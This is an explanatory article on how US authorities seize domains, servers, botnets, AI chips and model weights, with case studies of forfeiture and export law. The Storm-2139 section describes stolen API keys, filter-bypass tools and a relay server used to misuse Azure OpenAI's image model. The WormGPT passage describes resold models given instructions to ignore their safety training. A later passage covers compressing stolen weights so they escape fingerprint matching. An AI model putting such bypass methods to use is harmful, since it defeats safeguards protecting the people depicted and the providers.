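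In 2008 a Kentucky judge ordered the seizure of 141 domain names of gambling sites, most of them run from abroad. The order relied on a law written with slot machines in mind that allows officials to take "gambling devices". An appeals court blocked the order in 2009, ruling that a domain name is not such a device. The Kentucky Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2010 without deciding that question. The trade associations and lawyers contesting the seizure did not represent any identified owner, so under the same rule as in *422 Casks* they could not object to it. The owners had to choose between appearing in a Kentucky court and losing their domains. Some eventually paid to settle, including bwin.party, which paid $15 million in 2013.

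It remains doubtful whether a court would read an old statute about devices to cover a model. But a state may not need to win that argument if the owner would rather settle than come forward.

### The Russian account network

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names used by what it called an "artificial intelligence-enhanced" bot farm, a large set of fake accounts run by software. Russian operators had used a program named Meliorator to invent people, many of them supposedly American, and to post messages supporting the Russian government under their names on X. According to warrants described by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the accounts dated from 2022 and a senior editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT was behind them.

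The operators used these two domains for email, and no member of the public visited them. Every account on X needs an email address to register and to receive confirmation codes. Once the FBI controlled the domains, the operators could no longer use those addresses to create accounts or recover old ones. The department cited two legal grounds for the seizure: the sanctions statute, because the Russian security service was using American domain names, and the money laundering laws, because someone had paid for them.

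SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) notes that the department only searched the 968 accounts, although early coverage described them as seized. X then voluntarily suspended the accounts for breaking its terms of service, which took the fake people offline without requiring forfeiture law.

The seizure did not include Meliorator. Investigators had traced the purchase of the domains to its lead developer, but they had no way to take the software from people in Russia, who could register new names and start again. Doppelganger, a related Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites, suggests how quickly that can happen. The department seized 32 of its domains in September 2024, and DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) found related sites still publishing a month later. One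 of them, Recent Reliable News, had moved from rrn.world to rrn.so.

### Taking or copying a server

To seize a server, agents take a search warrant to the data centre, where the hosting company's staff identify the machine. The agents can carry it away or make an image, an exact copy of its disks, and check the copy against the original with a digital fingerprint. They may copy the machine's working memory first, because that disappears when the power goes off. If the service runs on a cloud account, there may be no particular machine to take, so the provider instead copies the customer's files for the police and suspends the account.

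Removing a server stops the service until the operator restores it from a backup elsewhere. Imaging the server, which means copying its disks, preserves evidence but leaves the service running. Either method would often capture a model, since an AI server has to load its weights from somewhere, though the files may be encrypted or on another machine. Police have probably acquired models this way without looking for them, but there is no well-known case of police taking a server to get the weights.

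Servers also tend to have more than one user. In June 2011 the FBI raided a data centre in Virginia used by DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company. DigitalOne complained that the agents were interested in one customer but took machines serving dozens. The machines included a server used by Instapaper, an article-saving app unconnected to the investigation.

The Megaupload case had the same problem on a far larger scale. Megaupload was a file-storage site. Its founder, Kim Dotcom, and several colleagues were indicted in Virginia in January 2012 for copyright crimes. The government seized the site's domain names and searched more than 1,100 servers that Megaupload rented from Carpathia, an American hosting company. The servers held about 25 petabytes, enough for several million feature films. Agents copied the parts they wanted, and within two weeks prosecutors told the court that they had finished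 and that the hosting companies could start deleting data.

Many Megaupload customers had stored lawful files on servers the company rented from Carpathia, and the government had frozen the money for the rent. Carpathia said that keeping the servers cost it $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio, had lost his own copies of his videos in a hard-drive crash shortly before the raid, and he asked the court for access to the files. The prosecutors answered that they had only copied some data, no longer controlled the servers and owed him nothing. After years of motions, Goodwin still had no order for the return of his files. In the Netherlands, another host, LeaseWeb, wiped 630 Megaupload servers in early 2013, saying that nobody had asked for them for a year.

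The site never reopened, but Dotcom launched a successor, Mega, exactly a year after the raid. A company that rents out AI chips would be in a position like Carpathia's. Customers the government isn't targeting may keep their only copy of a fine-tuned model on the company's machines, and the government can cut off their access without formally seizing anything of theirs.

### Redirecting a botnet

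A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each infected machine regularly contacts a control server for instructions, often finding the server by looking up a domain name.

Police can exploit this behaviour. They obtain an order against the registry, as with CFake, but point the domain at their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then contact the sinkhole, which sends no commands but records their IP addresses so that internet providers can warn the owners. The malicious program stays on each computer, so the criminals may regain control if it has another way to reach them.

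Some botnets have no central server. In these peer-to-peer botnets, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so there is no single domain name to redirect. Sality, a Russian botnet of this type, lasted 23 years before the authorities and security companies brought it down in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

Botnets with central servers are taken down sooner, but they also come back. In June 2026, for example, police and Microsoft took down the servers and domains of StealC, a program that steals passwords, as part of Operation Endgame, a long-running international campaign against malware (Underhill, 2026, *Operation Endgame Disrupts StealC Malware Infrastructure*). The operators rebuilt the infrastructure in under five months. In November police dismantled more than 100 StealC servers in a wider action that disrupted 235 servers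 and 257 domains used by three malware families (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down StealC malware servers for second time this year*). Investigators recovered some 6.4 million stolen logins, but the action led to no arrests or charges.

German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host, which promises customers that it will ignore complaints and police requests. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that Virtualine had boasted on a hackers' forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". The FBI had seized Virtualine's main domain in October. Seizing a host's domain does not turn off the machines it rents out, and police still had to deal with the StealC servers in November. Someone running an illegal AI service would have good reason to choose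 such a host, because the usual method of seizure depends on a company that obeys the court.

### Deleting code from other people's computers

The police can also remove the malicious program. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 governs search warrants, and until December 2016 a magistrate judge could normally authorise searches only within one federal district. Cleaning up a botnet could therefore have required a separate application in every district with an infected computer. Paragraph (b)(6) now lets one judge authorise remote access to computers elsewhere if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers and the damaged machines are in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, and in practice they often do this after the clean-up.

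The rule allows officers to search computers and to "seize or copy" information, but it does not mention deletion. The Justice Department treats deleting malware as a way of seizing it, and judges have accepted this in several cases.

In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to spy on computers around the world, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of the server that gave orders to one version of PlugX, and they found that this version would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to check that it did not affect anything else on a computer. It then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and had sent the command to the infected computers by early January. Because this version spread through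 USB sticks, an old stick could infect a computer again.

In the newest case, from 12 November 2026, the US Justice Department and its partners removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers with court authorisation, according to the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Many of the servers belonged to ordinary websites that hackers had broken into. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and led to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. It is too early to tell whether Gootloader will return.

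Police could not simply use the same procedure to delete a model. If hackers were running one on thousands of hijacked computers, the second part of the rule would fit well, and the owners would want the model gone. But a developer's own server is not a damaged computer, so the government would have to rely on the part about concealed locations. It would also have to persuade a judge that destroying someone's property before any court has ordered its forfeiture counts as seizing it. The owners of the PlugX computers did not want PlugX, and nobody came to court to defend it, but a developer might well come to court to defend its model. Unlike PlugX, weight files also contain no command that makes them delete themselves.

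### Private suits and Storm-2139

Companies can obtain similar orders without involving police or prosecutors. Microsoft has done this for more than a decade, in much the same way each time. It sues the operators as "John Does", since it rarely knows their names, and asks the court to keep the case sealed at first. It then requests a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants, arguing that they would move their servers if warned. The order directs a registry to hand control of the domains to Microsoft. It normally lasts 14 days, during which Microsoft tries to notify the defendants, usually by email, and asks for an injunction that lasts until the case ends. The defendants seldom appear. Microsoft does not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that anyone committed a crime.

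Microsoft used this procedure in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. This is probably the closest case so far to the seizure of an AI service. The group collected passwords and keys that Microsoft's customers had left on public websites, and used them to get into the customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. Some members wrote tools to get around the safety filters, others adapted the tools and sold access, and the buyers made sexual images, many of celebrities. One tool let people use the DALL-E image generator without writing code. A relay server passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, so the requests appeared to come from a paying customer.

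Microsoft sued ten John Does in Virginia. Its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* cites several laws, including the computer-crime statute and the copyright provisions against circumventing technical protections. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the scheme. In *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, a Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company was redirecting the domain's traffic to its own sinkhole for analysis. The court also let Microsoft demand information from third parties early in the case and have evidence preserved where the group's infrastructure was hosted.

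This information proved at least as useful as the domain. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. Members of the group had begun to blame one another, some by writing to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft did not mention the service reopening elsewhere, but only about two months had passed, and Microsoft, as the plaintiff, had an interest in presenting its lawsuit as a success.

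Microsoft's other cases give reason for caution, because the targets tried to recover within months. In December 2023 Microsoft seized the websites of Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts in bulk, and sign-up traffic fell by about 60 per cent, according to Microsoft. By the following July the group had tried to set up new infrastructure, and Microsoft had to sue again. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* records that the company and its partners took about 2,300 domains from Lumma, another password stealer, in May 2025. The security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity had returned to near its old level within about two months. Microsoft now treats the Lumma case as permanent work and keeps taking new domains as they appear.

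In the Storm-2139 case, DALL-E ran on Microsoft's own servers throughout. The defendants never had the model itself, and Microsoft could shut them out by cancelling the stolen keys. It needed the court for the group's website and for records held by other companies, because it controlled neither.

### Nudify sites and criminal chatbots

Unlike CFake, a nudify site runs a model for its visitors, who upload a photograph and receive a fake nude. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024 under consumer-protection law. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked users in California. The suit pressured the operators but did not take their models, so an operator who left the business could still sell the model to someone else.

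Police do not appear to have seized a criminal chatbot yet. WormGPT, which its maker advertised to fraudsters in 2023 as a chatbot without safety rules, closed that August after the journalist Brian Krebs identified the person behind it. Others soon used the name. In 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one was xAI's Grok and the other Mistral's Mixtral, both with added instructions to ignore their safety training. xAI can cut off a seller who misuses Grok through a paid account. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so if police took that seller's domain and server, the seller could download the weights again and reopen under another name.

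## How are AI chips and data centres seized?

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI system to seize under forfeiture law, because a chip is a physical object and taking it deprives the owner of it. A chatbot seller can download Mixtral again after a raid, but still needs another machine to run it on. The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced chips, so its officers can seize a chip because of where it is going, without having to show how it was used.

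### The export and customs statutes

The oldest relevant statute, 22 U.S.C. § 401, dates from June 1917, when Congress wanted to stop illegal arms shipments. According to the text and notes in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress extended it in 1953 to goods that had already left the country. In 1997, Congress also let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department licenses chip exports, seize commodities and technology.

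Customs officers and Justice Department agents can seize goods if they have probable cause to believe that someone intends to export them illegally. They can take chips from a warehouse in Texas before anyone has booked a flight for them, and can also seize the lorry used to move them. The Commerce Department's own power covers goods that are being exported but not those that have already left the country. This limit would matter if a smuggled server came back to the United States for repair.

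The word "technology" might one day cover model weights. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

A customs statute, 19 U.S.C. § 1595a(d), similarly requires forfeiture of merchandise that someone exports or tries to export "contrary to law", along with any property used to help export it. Neither this statute nor section 401 requires a conviction.

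Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4819), a person convicted of wilfully breaking export controls forfeits any of their own property that they used in the offence, gained from it, or illegally exported or intended to export. The same section makes it unlawful to buy, store or use an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A data-centre operator who wilfully runs smuggled chips can therefore be imprisoned for up to 20 years, the same maximum as for the smuggler.

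The 2018 Act uses the procedures of the drug forfeiture statute, which let a court take substitute property. If the chips are already in Shenzhen, the court can probably take something else the smuggler owns, such as a house. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, without a criminal trial.

### Weaker protection for owners

Few of the protections in CAFRA, the 2000 reform act, apply to a chip seized on its way to China. The exemptions in 18 U.S.C. § 983(i) cover section 401 as well as the customs laws, according to *Customs Carve-Out to CAFRA*, a guide on a Tampa defence lawyers' website. Owners therefore cannot use CAFRA's innocent-owner defence. The Congressional Research Service explains that an owner's innocence is irrelevant in civil forfeiture unless the statute provides otherwise, and section 401 does not.

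Suppose a distributor sells $10 million of servers on credit and records a security interest in them until the buyer pays. Without the distributor's knowledge, the buyer packs them for shipment to Hong Kong with false papers. In a case under CAFRA, the distributor could keep its share by proving its innocence. In a case under section 401, it would have to ask for remission, in which the government gives up some of what it has won. The government might well agree, but it would not have to.

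The claimant also bears the burden of proof once the government has shown probable cause. That burden could decide a case in which the only evidence of a Chinese buyer is an ambiguous chat message. The claimant may have as little as 20 days to file a claim and normally posts a bond of at most $5,000, which is far less than the price of a server.

Customs officers have a reasonable argument for special rules at a port, where goods can leave within hours and exporters are supposed to know the law. The argument is weaker when agents seize chips from a warehouse far inland and have months to prepare the case.

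Whether the exemption applies depends on which statute prosecutors choose. If they seek to forfeit the smuggler's bank account as laundered money, CAFRA applies and an innocent part-owner of the account has a defence. Criminal forfeiture under the 2018 Act would also be better for the distributor, because it reaches only the convicted person's interest. A prosecutor who wants the chips themselves has an obvious reason to use section 401, because it is exempt from CAFRA.

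### What officers have caught

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led by Houston prosecutors, produced what seems to be the largest announced seizure of smuggled AI chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025), Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026.

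Agents also arrested two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who were both in custody when the department announced the case. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". They also allege that after federal officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan discussed a cover story for getting it back.

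A Florida case shows that seizure depends heavily on investigators acting before the goods leave. In November 2025 prosecutors in Tampa charged four people over chips bought through Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment described four shipments. Two reached China, carrying 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Investigators stopped the other two, which contained ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

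The largest case by value has not led to any announced seizure of servers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two other men. The indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers for them in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Once the real servers had gone, the men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera filmed one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

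Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes reports that Sun must cooperate with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. It also reports that two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant.

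In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the hardware in these four prosecutions. The Gatekeeper seizure, which included some cash, equals about 5 per cent of that total. Prosecutors may have seized more without announcing it, but most of the hardware seems to have escaped seizure. Section 401 still makes that hardware forfeitable, but this is of little use while it is in a Chinese data centre.

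Countries along the route can sometimes act where American officers cannot. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. They alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

A change in the licensing rules may help more than further arrests. In some of the American cases, the declared destination was Malaysia or Singapore. Shipments there did not need a licence at the time, so to seize the boxes, an officer at the airport would have had to show that they were really going to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An unlicensed shipment to any other buyer in those countries would be illegal as it left, and officers could seize it without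 knowing where it would end up. Honest buyers will also have to wait for licences.

### Taking a whole cluster

There is no well-known case of a government forfeiting an entire AI cluster. Cryptocurrency mining, which also uses racks of specialised chips, offers a small precedent. In 2021 Malaysian police crushed 1,069 mining machines with a steamroller after seizing them from people who had stolen electricity to run them. But those machines were together worth little more than $1 million, and no hospital or university used them.

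Prosecutors can seldom use the export statutes against a cluster that is staying in the United States, so they would need to connect it to some other crime. Suppose a cloud company has 8,000 chips, worth $240 million, in a rented building in Ohio. Its managers launder money for a drug gang by selling the gang computing time it never uses and returning the payments as consulting fees. They also spend $60 million of the gang's money on 2,000 of the chips.

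Those 2,000 chips are the easiest to forfeit because the government can trace them to the drug money. For the other 6,000, it would have to argue that they were involved in the laundering because the sham contracts would not have been believable without a real data centre. The company would answer that racks used only by honest customers have no "substantial connection" to the offence. A court might well divide the cluster on that basis.

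The company's managers know about the crime, but nobody else does. In a civil case under CAFRA, the parties would stand roughly as follows.

| Part of the data centre | Who has an interest | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | A property company and its mortgage bank | Real property; both can claim as innocent owners |
| Cooling plant, generators and heavy wiring | Usually the property company, depending on the lease | Probably real property if fixed to the building |
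| Chips and servers | The cloud company, and a fund that lent $150 million against them | Personal property; the fund can claim as an innocent owner |
| Power contract | The cloud company and the electricity supplier | A contract right; the supplier has no claim to the chips for unpaid bills |
| A hospital's own servers in a locked cage | The hospital | The hospital can claim them |
| Computing time rented by a start-up | The start-up, under its contract | Probably no claim to any chip |

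If the government won all 8,000 chips and sold them for the full $240 million, it would keep at most $90 million after repaying the fund's loan. AI chips lose value quickly, so a three-year case might leave the government with nothing. A court can order an early sale of property that is losing value or costs too much to keep, and hold the money until the case ends.

The fund would be much worse off if the managers had instead planned to ship the 2,000 chips to China, because the government could then take those chips under section 401 and the fund would have to ask for remission. The fund could still prove its innocence if prosecutors pursued the other 6,000 chips under the laundering statute.

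The building is harder to take than the chips because its owner is normally entitled to a hearing before the government seizes it. *Customs Carve-Out to CAFRA* notes that the separate statute on real property applies to all civil forfeitures, including those that section 983(i) exempts from the other reforms. The property company also has a good defence on the facts if it only collected rent.

Without power and cooling, the government could not run the chips and could only resell them. The power contract may therefore be worth more than it looks, because a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. The government could in theory forfeit the cloud company's rights under the contract, but someone would have to keep paying for the electricity, and the contract may let the supplier cancel if the customer changes.

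The start-up in the last row has the least protection and perhaps the most to lose. It may be halfway through training a model when law enforcement agents arrive. If it saved recent copies of the weights elsewhere, it can resume training once it finds other chips to rent. If its only copy is on the cloud company's disks, it is like the Megaupload customer who lost his sports videos. It still has whatever rights it had in its data, but it lacks the kind of interest in the machine that would let it contest the forfeiture.

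Prosecutors could avoid much of this damage by leaving the cluster where it is. They could ask a court to bar the company from selling or moving the chips and to appoint an outside manager to run the business during the case. The Justice Department's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual 2023* (2023) has separate guidance on operating businesses, on tenants of buildings in forfeiture cases and on appointing managers and monitors. It also prohibits the use of seized property, so an agency could not use the 8,000 chips for its own computing before winning them.

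Law enforcement agents also have practical reasons to leave the cluster in place. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks holds 72 chips and weighs well over a tonne. The agents would need engineers to disconnect it and a suitable place to store it, and removing one rack can halt a training job running across a hundred others.

### Location checks and off-switches

Officers need to know where a chip is before they can seize it, and the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, is meant to help them find it. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA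 ride* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Banks's office. The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

The bill has become less demanding. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) required every covered chip to have a mechanism for checking its location before export. The committee's 2026 version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be a technical check on the chip or just periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that smugglers can prepare for periodic audits and argues that inspections should be random. The rows of dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection.

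Smugglers would find it harder to get a replica past a technical check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because the network may just have been busy. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, favours this method and notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100 chips. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the key, or avoid it by taking the chip offline, though a missing reply would be a reason to investigate.

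In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which suggests that some form of checking is feasible.

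The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. The November licensing rule gives this argument some support. It burdens honest buyers in five countries because officials cannot tell which buyers there will resell to China.

Unlike a location check, an off-switch would stop a chip from working, even if the chip were in Shenzhen, where American officers cannot seize it. Nvidia has strongly opposed the idea. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He accepted tools such as remote wiping on a phone, because the owner chooses to use them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers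 may avoid a product that the American government can turn off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

The security objection is strongest against a single shutdown command that works on every chip, because one stolen key could disable the chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. Designers could instead make each chip stop working unless it receives a new licence every few months. This would limit the damage from any one theft, but a lost connection or a licensing error could stop a lawful user's machines.

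An off-switch would also avoid the procedures that protect owners in a forfeiture case. The buyer would still own the disabled chip, so there would be no forfeiture to contest. Someone who bought it second-hand in good faith would be left with a chip that doesn't work and perhaps a claim against the seller.

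## What does seizure achieve when weights can be copied?

Forfeiture law assumes that once the state seizes something, the owner no longer has it. This is true of a server that customs officers take from a smuggler, and of some digital property, most clearly cryptocurrency. But seizing a weight file usually doesn't deprive the owner of the weights, because any other copies stay where they were.

### Taking a bitcoin

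A bitcoin is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows how many coins are at each address. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) explains that each address has a private key, which works like a password, and that only someone with the key can authorise a transfer. Agents who find a suspect's key can use it to send the coins to a new address whose key only the government has. Once the network has recorded the transfer, the suspect's key can no longer move those coins.

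Law enforcement agents have to move the coins because keys can be copied like any other data. Software can rebuild a key from a "seed phrase", a list of words, and a suspect may have left that list with a relative. If the agents took only the suspect's laptop, the relative could still empty the address. Once the agents have transferred the coins, the ledger rejects any attempt to move them with the old key. No similar mechanism stops the remaining copies of a model from running after one is seized.

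The largest forfeiture case in American history concerns about 127,271 bitcoin, worth some $15 billion when prosecutors in Brooklyn filed the case in October 2025. They allege that Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online, and that he laundered the profits partly through bitcoin mining. The prosecutors rely on the criminal proceeds and money laundering provisions that could also apply to weights.

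The government has not explained how it got the coins. According to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), someone took them from LuBian, a mining business, in December 2020, and they did not move until mid-2024. Chen, who denies the charges, asked the court on 10 March 2026 to dismiss the case and make the government explain. Prosecutors replied that Chen has no standing. Dozens of others claim the coins, including people with American judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks, who say LuBian mined them in Iran. In March, a New York court let hundreds of people injured on 9/11 seek damages from Iran (Setty, *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin*, 2026). Lawyers for scam victims told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that the Justice Department seemed set on rejecting their claims. By late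 March the coins had fallen in value to about $9 billion, and the judge had not decided who owns them.

Whoever wins will have sole control of the coins, just as Chen's side lost all use of them when someone moved them in 2020. Sole control also lets the government undo a theft. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a case over $1.1 billion that North Korean hackers had taken from the exchange Binance a month earlier. If Binance gets those coins back, it will have what it had before. A laboratory that recovers a stolen copy of its weights can't be sure it has regained sole control, since the thief may have made another copy.

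### How long a copy takes

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. Its weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They fit on a two-terabyte drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

Transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. Kimi K3 is about 12.5 trillion bits, so sending it at a billion bits a second takes about 12,500 seconds, or three and a half hours. The table also gives times for LLaMA, a much smaller Meta model whose weights leaked in 2023.

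| Connection speed | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | LLaMA (about 220 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second, a common home speed | 35 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second, ordinary in a data centre | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |

Real transfers are somewhat slower. But even if a judge issues a warrant on the day the police ask for it, as in the CFake case, a thief with a fast connection may have enough time to make dozens of copies. Laboratories can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started doing this. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, transferring a model the size of Kimi K3 would take two weeks, during which somebody might notice the theft.

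Police also make copies, and copying may not count as seizure. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), FBI agents used a Russian hacker's password to download files from computers in Russia. A federal judge in Seattle held that they had not seized the files, because the owner could still use them. Some lawyers disagree, but whether or not copying counts as seizure, a developer loses only secrecy if agents image its disks and leave them running.

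### One guarded copy

Seizure works best against a laboratory that has kept its weights private. The laboratory will have many copies, on the servers that answer customers and in backups, but all of them are on machines that it or its cloud company controls. If law enforcement agents had a full list of those machines, they could take or wipe every copy at once, and the laboratory would lose the model much as Chen's side lost the bitcoin.

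The developer would still have its training code, data and staff, so it could train the model again if it could afford the computing time, unless the government also took the code and data or a court forbade retraining. The government's agents would also have to trust that their list of copies was complete, which is as hard to check as it is when a court orders deletion.

The government would then have to guard the weights itself, and it has failed to protect dangerous software before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world the following month. If the purpose is to keep a model out of circulation, destroying the seized copies is probably safer than storing them.

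### A few known copies

Suppose the engineer who copied a laboratory's secret weights to rented cloud storage has also sold a copy to a company in Texas and put a third on a drive in a friend's flat. Agents could still get everything back, but they would have to reach all three places at almost the same time. If they raided the company first, the engineer could use the next 21 minutes to send the cloud copy somewhere else.

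The cloud copy is the easiest of the three to deal with, because the storage company can freeze the account before the engineer hears about it. The drive is the hardest, because nobody can lock it remotely and investigators may not know it exists. A court could order the engineer to name everyone who has the weights, but the engineer might refuse, citing the right against self-incrimination.

Hosting companies can help find copies by searching their storage for the file's digital fingerprint, but this works only for exact copies. For example, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, hosted on Hugging Face, is a version of Kimi K3 that someone outside Moonshot compressed by storing each number less precisely, at about 2.5 bits. Its fingerprint would not match the original's. Such compression is routine and lawful for an open-weight model, but a thief could do the same to a stolen one.

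Most publicly known incidents from 2025 and 2026 did not involve stolen weights. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly got access through one of Anthropic's vendors to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability (Davies 2026, Euronews). The Next Web adds that a contractor's employee seems to have helped them, and that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's systems. If that is right, the forum members could use the model but never had a copy of its weights, and Anthropic could shut them out by closing the accounts.

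In early 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets about software that helps graphics processors run AI efficiently, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Employee Found Guilty For AI Trade Secret Theft* (2026). xAI has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the trade-secret law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that even if the code was taken, xAI might be unable to prove that it contributed to a rival's model. Law enforcement can seize a drive containing stolen code, but has no obvious way to tell whether another company's weights reflect ideas from that code.

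### After a public leak

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge Today. A torrent has no central server for police to seize, because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta acknowledged in a statement that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and said it would go on sharing its models with researchers (Nellis, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

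Meta also sent copyright notices. Later that month GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, took down llama-dl, a program the developer Shawn Presser had written to download the weights. The notice made the leaked files slightly harder to find but had no effect on people who already had them. By then, other programmers had got the smaller versions of LLaMA running on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

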